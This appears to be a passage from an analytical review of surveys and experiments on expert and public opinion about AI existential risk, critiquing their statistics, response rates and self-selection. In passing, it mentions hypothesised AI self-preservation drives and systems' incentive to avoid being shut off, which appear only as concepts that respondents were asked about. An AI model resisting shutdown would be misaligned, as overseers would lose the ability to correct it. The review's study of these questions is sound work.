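Fewer than 111 people seem to have answered the relevant questions. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% had other jobs. No whole number of academics out of 111 gives 66.3%, but the percentages fit a total of 86 people, with 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Elsewhere the paper gives group sizes of 73, 18, 10 and 9, which look like the same proportions multiplied by 111 and rounded down.

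Probably only seven of the eight safety researchers rated the statements. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, 1.29 is 9/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), and eight people could not have produced these averages. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where Field was also a fellow when running the survey.

The safety researchers' average for "risks are overstated" was 1.70 points below the academics'. Even with only seven people, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than three times what random variation would typically produce in groups of this size. It is also expected, since people who join a safety fellowship are unlikely to think the risks are overstated. The result provides little evidence about safety researchers elsewhere and doesn't show whether the fellows became concerned before or after they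 joined. The difference of 0.30 between academics and industry is smaller than the typical random variation, so it is no evidence that those two groups disagree.

The low response rate is also a problem, since experts interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Field acknowledges this and separates the occupational groups partly for that reason, but this can't correct for interested academics answering more often than uninterested ones.

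### Familiarity and concern

Field asked people how well they knew eight terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, with answers ranging from "never heard of it" to "know it well". This table shows the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Machine-learning term | Unfamiliar | AI safety term | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | AI alignment problem | 33% |
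| Logistic regression | 2% | Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as survival. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

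The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it.

Respondents may also know an idea without knowing its name. For example, 43% barely recognised the term "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, as many engineers do every day. Similarly, 51% expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though far fewer knew the name of the theory that predicts them.

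Field describes the link between unfamiliarity with safety concepts and lack of concern as strong, but the correlations are weaker than that suggests:

| Familiarity with | AIs will be tools | Risks overstated | Can turn AIs off | Self-preservation drives | Researchers should be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
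| Instrumental convergence | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. The last column comes closest to measuring concern, and its correlations are all close to zero.

Field marks 11 of these 15 correlations as statistically significant, including the one of −0.10. This must be a mistake. The significance tests in the appendix imply that about 83 people answered both questions in each pair. With that many people, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level, and only four of the 15 do. The paper's stars seem to be based on the size of each correlation, with one star from 0.1, two from 0.2 and three from 0.3. None of the 15 would remain significant after the strictest standard correction for running so many tests.

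The seven safety researchers could account for most of the link on their own. Their average for "risks are overstated" was 1.56 points below the overall average of 3.13, or 1.31 standard deviations. Suppose their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is a guess. If familiarity and concern were completely unrelated among the other 76 people, the whole sample would still have a correlation of about

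−(7 / 76) × 1.5 × 1.31 = −0.18

compared with the −0.23 that Field found. Recalculating the correlations without the safety researchers would show whether familiarity matters among ordinary academics and engineers.

People who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised topic in machine learning, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Agreement with that statement was less strongly correlated with familiarity with alignment (−0.09) or instrumental convergence (−0.14). Field notes that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. Skeptics and concerned experts could therefore each accuse the other side of not knowing enough, as participants in the 2022 tournament did.

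### Which comes first

If the link between familiarity and concern is real, it may be because learning the arguments makes people more concerned, in which case some skeptics would change their minds if they read more. It may also be because people who are already concerned seek out the arguments and pick up the vocabulary. Field leans towards the first explanation, suggesting that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. A single round of questions can't distinguish between the two.

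Field did include an experiment that could have helped. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. One was an essay on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Another was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario. The third was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about technologies other than AI. The last was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, which served as a baseline because it did not mention AGI or existential risk.

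Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and no text clearly had more effect than the others. Field suggests that experts' worldviews may be resistant to change. But only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Comparing final ratings between two groups of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations, which for "risks are overstated" is a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after is more sensitive, but the texts took less than five minutes to read, so one would expect a small effect.

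Which texts experts read may matter more than how much they read. In a pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, about 28 machine-learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers, especially a series by Steinhardt. Their least favourite was a talk by Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose step-by-step estimate some participants in the 2022 tournament had copied. They often complained that the pieces were too philosophical or speculative and lacked empirical evidence.

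These researchers had heard the arguments and still disliked some of the best-known versions, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason for skepticism. The pilot did not measure whether anyone's risk estimate changed. One reader pointed out that the popular pieces were also less forceful about existential risk, so the researchers may have been reacting to the conclusion as well as the style.

### A public event at Harvard

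In a better-known attempt to measure the effect of the arguments, Kestin and Soares (2026) did ask for probabilities, though from a general audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports their survey of people at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

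Before and after the event, audience members each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They were asked to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised their estimates. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The median jumped 20 points because the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, which makes the effect look larger than it was. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

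After the event, Kestin and Soares also asked people how much they had already known about the arguments:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

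The pattern is only partly consistent with learning. People who had already heard the arguments had less left to learn, but they should also have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, and familiarity was not significantly correlated with estimates before the event. Afterwards the correlation was −0.25, so people more familiar with the arguments tended to give lower estimates, the opposite of what Field's results would suggest.

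Perhaps the effect of hearing the arguments fades, or people who follow the subject for longer also hear good replies. The result might also depend on who chose to attend. People who already knew the subject might have come out of general interest, while people who knew little about it may have come to an evening talk with that title only if they were already worried. The newcomers in the room would then be much more worried than newcomers in general, which would hide any difference that familiarity normally makes.

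Even before the talk, the audience's median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour listening to a persuasive speaker among people who seemed to agree, and the change might not have lasted a week. About 180 people attended, but Kestin and Soares could compare answers for only 89. Another 40 answered only the first survey. If they were less convinced than those who stayed to answer the second, the results overstate the effect. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, too few to conclude that experts became less worried.

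Along with the estimates, confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But newcomers who hear mainly one side of a dispute could also become more confident, whether or not that side is right.

### Experiments with a control group

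*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that exposure itself changes opinions. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms such as bias, five about benefits, or none.

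People who saw the existential-risk headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who saw nothing. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points and no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Because people were assigned to groups at random, a prior interest in AI risk can't explain the difference. So exposure can raise concern, at least briefly and by a small amount.

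It is less clear how far this applies to experts' probabilities. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that their capability question did not separate how likely a disaster was from how bad it would be. Their participants also saw alarming headlines rather than arguments, and most presumably knew much less about AI than NeurIPS authors do.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Vael Gates put the arguments to AI researchers in person. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates spoke to 97 of them in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or another leading conference, and found the other five through recommendations. Random selection avoids the main problem with the Harvard audience, though researchers could still decline to take part.

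In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, which draws on conversations of 40 to 60 minutes with researchers, Gates counts them as sympathetic if they accepted two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is also dangerous. Accepting both does not commit a researcher to a particular probability of catastrophe.

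Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were more likely to be sympathetic to its arguments. Gates describes this link as weak but fairly robust, and Field later found a similar one with a different sample and different questions. The same two explanations apply to Gates's result, since the researchers had come across the subject for their own reasons before Gates called.

Belief that AGI will ever arrive mattered more. Gates calls it approximately a prerequisite for concern about AI risk, and researchers who expected AGI sooner were more interested in working on alignment. Some skepticism about catastrophe may therefore come from skepticism about AI progress. The researchers Gates studied gave their views before ChatGPT existed, and those who doubted AGI because of the limits of the systems they knew may have since changed their minds.

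Sympathetic researchers also tended to be at higher-ranked universities. The correlation was 0.37 among the 67 people whose university had a ranking, which accounts for 14% of the variation. They also had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers a researcher has written. Both findings count against the idea that only people who know little about machine learning take the arguments seriously. But prestige is a rough guide to knowledge, and Gates examined dozens of relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some probably arose by chance.

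A researcher's subfield may also matter. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them for good results, tended to be more sympathetic, while those in computer vision tended to be less interested in alignment. Reinforcement learning researchers have probably seen agents pursue rewards in unintended ways, whereas people who build systems to label photographs have little reason to think about goals. Gates calls the subfield data chaotic and doesn't trust most of it.

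Interest in working on alignment was a poor measure of sympathy for the arguments. Researchers seem to have thought they were being asked whether they could find a project close to their existing work. Gates also tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them, and this probably hid some of the link between sympathy and interest.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. None of the 12 had said during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. Neither a researcher's timeline nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the interview had a lasting effect.

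Prior familiarity was barely correlated with whether people changed their minds during the interview (−0.06 for having heard of AI safety and −0.02 for having heard of alignment). At Harvard, familiarity had a correlation of −0.38 with the change in estimates. The Harvard audience rated their familiarity on a five-point scale, while Gates recorded only whether researchers had heard the terms, which could hide a difference between those who had read widely and those who knew only the name. Gates also asked whether beliefs had changed but not in which direction, so some of the 42 may have become more skeptical.

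## Who enters the field and who answers the surveys

Refusals were a possible problem for Gates's interviews, and nonresponse is a bigger problem for email surveys, because most people never reply. Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers also seem to contradict each other. In one, the typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something about as bad. In the other, only about 3% of respondents mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most.

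### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the first survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The team wrote to everyone whose address it could find and offered them $50 to take part, and about 15% responded.

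Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about extinction, assigned at random. Nearly all also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst effect was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Outcome | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
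|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Long-run effect is extremely bad, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

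These outcomes are broader than extinction alone, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 2022 tournament's.

Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The difference between the means is larger than random variation would usually produce in groups of this size, and the same pattern appeared in the 2022 edition of the survey. Naming a specific route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as it did when Tetlock's experts considered the break-up of Canada.

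The last question had the opposite effect. "Extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, so the answers should have been higher, but the mean was only 9%. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have led people to consider the other four.

Wording had an even larger effect on timelines. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Respondents who gave a year for a set probability expected machines to do every task in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a set year expected 34. Two professions with the same beliefs could therefore seem decades apart if researchers asked them different questions.

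The survey is now mainly a historical record. Respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than three. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but a literature search did not find them.

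Researchers may well have shorter timelines now, but that would not necessarily have raised their estimates of risk. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the median probabilities of extinction stayed the same and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

### The University College London survey

The second survey, by University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, questioned more than 4,000 researchers in universities, companies and governments in over 90 countries. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the 3,718 answers to one open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam tried sorting the answers automatically, then read and coded them by hand, and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement.

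The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came 16th, at 3.4%, behind worries that the public misunderstands AI (5.4%) and that there is too much hype about it (5.1%). The share who mentioned existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

The 3% is the share of answers that mentioned existential risk, perhaps along with something else. Karanam describes it as the researchers who were most worried about existential risk, but the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%, so many answers must have been counted in more than one.

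However, some related fears had their own categories, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding them to existential risk would give at most 12%. Some of those answers were probably about present-day systems, but a coder using broader categories could have reported a much larger minority worried about losing control of AI.

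### How both results can be true

Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can truthfully name misinformation as their main worry if they are certain that AI is already spreading it. The London survey had no questions about how likely anything was, and the AI Impacts questions in the table didn't cover what respondents worried about most.

Grace and colleagues found both patterns in their sample. When they asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, ranked by the share who chose "extreme". More than half thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

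About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had similarly mixed views.

Students also seemed more concerned about extinction when a survey raised it than when they were asked an open question. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) had 273 respondents. According to Kestin and Soares, about 40% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. But only nine students wrote about extinction when asked for their biggest concerns, although others may have left that question blank.

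People's top concerns don't necessarily match their ratings of severity either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their top three concerns from 24 kinds of risk. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among top concerns but 20th for severity. Part of this difference could come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks they specialised in but could choose their top concerns from the whole list.

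The different questions in the two researcher surveys may not fully explain their different results. One in ten of the AI Impacts respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. Most people who believed that would surely mention it when asked what worried them most, yet only 3.4% of the London respondents mentioned existential risk. The related categories could make up the difference only if nearly all of those answers were about the same fear. Some people may also have given a high number because they were asked for one, without otherwise thinking much about the risk. Or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers.

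### Who did not answer

Non-response bias is distortion caused by differences between the people who answer a survey and those who don't. Even a modest difference in willingness to answer could have affected the AI Impacts result. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the true share among everyone invited was 50%, response rates of 17.3% in the more worried half and 12.7% in the less worried half would still have produced the 58% figure and the actual overall response rate of 15%. With a slightly larger difference, the true median would be below 5%.

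The team tried to prevent this by sending an invitation that described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. According to AI Impacts, 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. In the extreme case that all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 49%, and the median would have dropped only to just below 5%.

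The team also looked up details about nonrespondents and compared them with respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part, and those who did tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Their lower response rate can't have changed the overall results much, because women made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited.

People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. Those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than other respondents and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, so more answers from this group would probably have raised the survey's estimate of risk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed 2025 version of the paper that senior and junior researchers gave similar probabilities of an extremely bad outcome.

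Estimates varied more with how much people had already thought about AI. Those who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher probabilities of disaster. As in Gates's interviews, it isn't clear whether the interest or the worry came first.

Even respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and fear of AI is unlikely to have been their reason for answering. This is the most convincing of the team's checks, because it means that committed safety researchers did not produce the 5% median by answering in large numbers. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

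The same check makes the 5% look less like expert judgement. Some of these people couldn't remember thinking about the question, and may have written 5% to mean "unlikely but possible". Grace doubts they meant a much smaller number, since someone expressing a tiny chance in whole numbers would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Many others gave 10% or more, which is hard to interpret as a tiny probability.

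Less is known about non-response in the London survey. AI Impacts compares its own survey with one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents, or about 4,250, and appears to be the London survey. That survey had a 4% response rate and excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts found no report of any attempt to measure or reduce non-response bias. AI Impacts has an interest in its own survey looking better, but a 4% response rate does leave more room for bias in either direction.

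### The critics and the reply

Some AI researchers thought the AI Impacts survey was biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear existential risk. He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. They did have to assume this for the question about long-run effects, but not for the three questions about extinction.

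Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part, so the survey's results omit a researcher who disliked its premise. It is hard to know how many others did the same. In 2024, AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

Another machine-learning researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and later regretted it, complaining that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Specifying how might not have lowered the estimates, though, since the version that named a cause, loss of control, had the highest median.

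Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of conferences for leaving out the main ones on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences often study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and nobody knows what estimates they would have given. Mitchell also suspected that busy senior people were less likely to answer. If so, it would have had little effect on the results, because seniority made little difference to estimates.

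Other critics pointed to the survey's ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Grace told Scientific American that this criticism was hard to prevent, but pointed to her essay on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She also said beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than people think.

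In the reply to critics, Grace added that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please its funders. Much of the money went to respondents, to raise the response rate and reduce bias.

This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the team distorted the answers, but it doesn't fully address the complaint about the choice of questions. A group with ties to people worried about extinction asked how likely extinction was, and a centre for responsible innovation asked an open question about worries. Each got a headline that suited its interests, even if both sets of respondents answered honestly.

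### Why people enter the field

Self-selection into the field can affect a survey's results even if everyone invited responds. The best evidence would come from asking people for an estimate before they entered the field and again some years later. A literature search found no study that had done this.

The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* compared 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI with 175 who had not. Those who had taken one tended to expect AI to exceed human abilities sooner, and were more likely to agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. The class might have changed their minds, or they might have taken it because they already thought AI would be important.

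Gates's interviews led a few researchers to do something new at work, which is some evidence that persuasion can come before entering the field. But that is a much smaller step than changing careers, and people who devote their careers to AI safety may have different motives.

The AI field as a whole seems to attract optimists, or to turn people into them. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described AI experts as far more optimistic about AI than the US public. People who work in AI safety, however, seem to be concerned, so the median of a group of "AI experts" depends heavily on how many safety researchers are in it.

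### Anthropic's staff and the public

Employees of AI companies also differ from the public in how soon they expect AI to reach particular abilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
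| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | More than half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes an August 2026 survey of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. When the team put people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that gap.

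All these results concern AI's abilities and economic effects, so they are only indirect evidence about estimates of catastrophe.

The team attributes the gap mainly to different experience with AI. Staff and the public linked the automation of their own jobs to higher unemployment in much the same way, so they don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. Staff also reported saving more time with AI, perhaps because much of their work is the kind that AI does well.

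Self-selection could produce the same results. People who doubted that AI would progress quickly had less reason to apply to Anthropic, while applicants could still share the public's view of unemployment. Staff also have a stake in the company's success, which could make them readier to believe in its technology. The figures cover only the employees who answered, and they may have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't.

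Anthropic could separate some of these explanations by asking new employees the same questions in their first week and again a year later. If 91% of new employees already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, working at the company could not be the main cause of their view. If their expectations started close to the public's and rose over the year, experience or the company's culture would be a more likely explanation.

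Anthropic's staff and the public disagreed about how capable AI would become, but agreed on how automation would affect unemployment. This is almost the reverse of the 2023 project, where the two sides largely agreed about AI's future abilities but not about the danger. Working at an AI company is therefore a good clue to someone's timeline, but a much weaker one to their p(doom).

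## Discipline and profession in two expert panels

Anthropic's staff expected much faster AI progress than the public did, so a person's employer may be a good predictor of their forecasts, and their discipline might be too. Economists have a reputation for doubting that AI will change much, while AI company staff have one for expecting it to change a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared these professions in two projects by asking them the same questions. Most of the questions concern AI's capabilities and effects on society, so we can use the answers to test whether profession predicts timelines. Only one set of questions, from mid-2026, was about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

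### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The larger project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025. It surveys the same people in waves, about once a month, and will continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the recruitment and the first three waves. The panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

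The team listed experts policymakers would be likely to consult. The computer scientists were highly cited AI researchers and authors of top-rated conference papers. The economists included well-known figures from across the discipline and specialists in AI and technology. The industry experts had worked on leading AI models or for well-funded AI companies, and the policy experts were research staff at institutions such as Brookings and RAND.

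| Field | People on the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These participants add up to 280, and the total of 339 presumably also includes people whom other invitees recommended. After the team sorted everyone by current job, the panel had 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry and 68 economists.

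Experts can earn $2,000 a year for completing every survey, plus prizes for accurate forecasts. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 90 minutes for superforecasters and 29 for the public.

Few people took part, so non-response bias is a concern. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the original list. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents. The team therefore gave more weight to underrepresented groups until the sample roughly matched the list on these and other characteristics, such as age and education.

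In LEAP, the weighting more than halved the influence of people from effective altruism but barely changed the forecasts of AI progress. This partly answers the criticism that they had too much influence on the experts' medians in the 2022 tournament. Weighting could still change forecasts of catastrophe, and it can't correct for characteristics that the team didn't record, such as how interested people were in the subject.

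### Differences between fields

Murphy and colleagues compared the fields on 68 forecasts from 14 questions with several dates and percentiles. Four fields make six pairs, so there were 68 × 6 = 408 comparisons. Only 32, or 7.8%, were statistically significant at the 5% level.

Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results. The other 12 may not mean much, because the forecasts are related. Someone who expects many driverless taxis in 2027 will usually expect many in 2030 too, so one difference, real or accidental, can produce several significant results.

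Comparisons within the panel could easily have missed moderate differences, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people in industry and 97 policy researchers. A comparison between two groups of 60 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/60) = 0.51 standard deviations. It would usually miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

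Even if the average forecasts of two fields differed by half a standard deviation, a person's field would still be a poor guide to their forecast. When the means of two equally large groups differ by d standard deviations, group membership accounts for (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) of the variation. For d = 0.5, this is 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 6%.

The panel's industry staff did not stand out as optimists, which seems to conflict with the survey of Anthropic's employees. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If staff at those companies have unusual views, the industry median could easily fail to reflect them. Also, the Anthropic survey compared staff with the public, and LEAP's experts differed from the public too. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. For example, the median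 expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

Superforecasters were closer to the experts than the public was. Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between superforecasters and experts in 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Part of the contrast with the public arises because the public's sample was much larger, so smaller differences from the experts could reach significance.

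Cliff's delta depends less on sample size. If every person in one group is paired with every person in the other, it is the share of pairs in which the first person's forecast is higher minus the share in which it is lower. Averaged over the forecasts, it was 0.16 between experts and the public and 0.098 between experts and superforecasters. If there were no ties, 0.098 would mean that the expert predicted faster progress than the superforecaster in about 55 of every 100 pairs.

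The two groups differed much more on some questions. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the revenue from recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. A general reluctance among superforecasters to predict change would not explain their higher forecast for drugs.

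Short-run accuracy also did little to predict people's views on AI. The team had earlier accuracy records for 832 members of the public, based on 24 questions about near-term events such as temperatures and share prices. The more and less accurate halves of this group gave statistically indistinguishable forecasts in 50% of the 68 cases. The more accurate half predicted less progress in 28% and more in 22%. In the 2022 tournament, too, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk.

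### Uncertainty and disagreement

Experts within each field disagreed widely, and many were also unsure of their own forecasts. To compare the two, the team used questions for which each person gave a middle estimate and a lower and upper one, marking the middle half of the outcomes they thought possible. It fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions and split the variance of the result:

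total variance = average variance within each forecaster + variance of the forecasters' means

Suppose two people forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist with. Ana thinks 10% and 20% are equally likely, and Ben thinks 20% and 30% are equally likely.

1. Ana's mean is 15%. Both of her possible outcomes are 5 percentage points away, so her variance is 5² = 25.
2. Ben's mean is 25%, and his variance is also 25. The average variance within forecasters is therefore 25.
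3. The two means are each 5 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between forecasters is 25.
4. The total is 50, with half of it due to uncertainty and half to disagreement.

The pooled distribution has the same total variance. It puts a 25% probability on 10%, 50% on 20% and 25% on 30%, which gives 0.25 × 10² + 0.25 × 10² = 50.

LEAP's experts were close to this even split, with 49% of the variance due to each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. Among the public, only 37% was due to uncertainty, so disagreement was larger relative to uncertainty than it was among the experts.

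Personality, thinking style and profession can help explain only the differences between people, which make up about half of the total variance. A trait that accounted for 10% of those differences would therefore account for about 5% of the total. Profession seems to explain very little of the differences between people, so most of the disagreement must be among people in the same field.

These proportions don't carry over to probabilities of catastrophe. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p), and nearly all of it counts as uncertainty when p is small. If two forecasters gave the medians of the two camps in the 2023 project, 0.12% and 20%, their average would be 10.06% and the total variance would be 0.1006 × 0.8994 = 0.0905. Each forecaster would be 0.0994 from the average, so the variance between them would be 0.0994² = 0.0099. The method would therefore attribute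 only 11% of the total variance to disagreement, even though one estimate is 167 times the other.

### How superforecasters changed their minds

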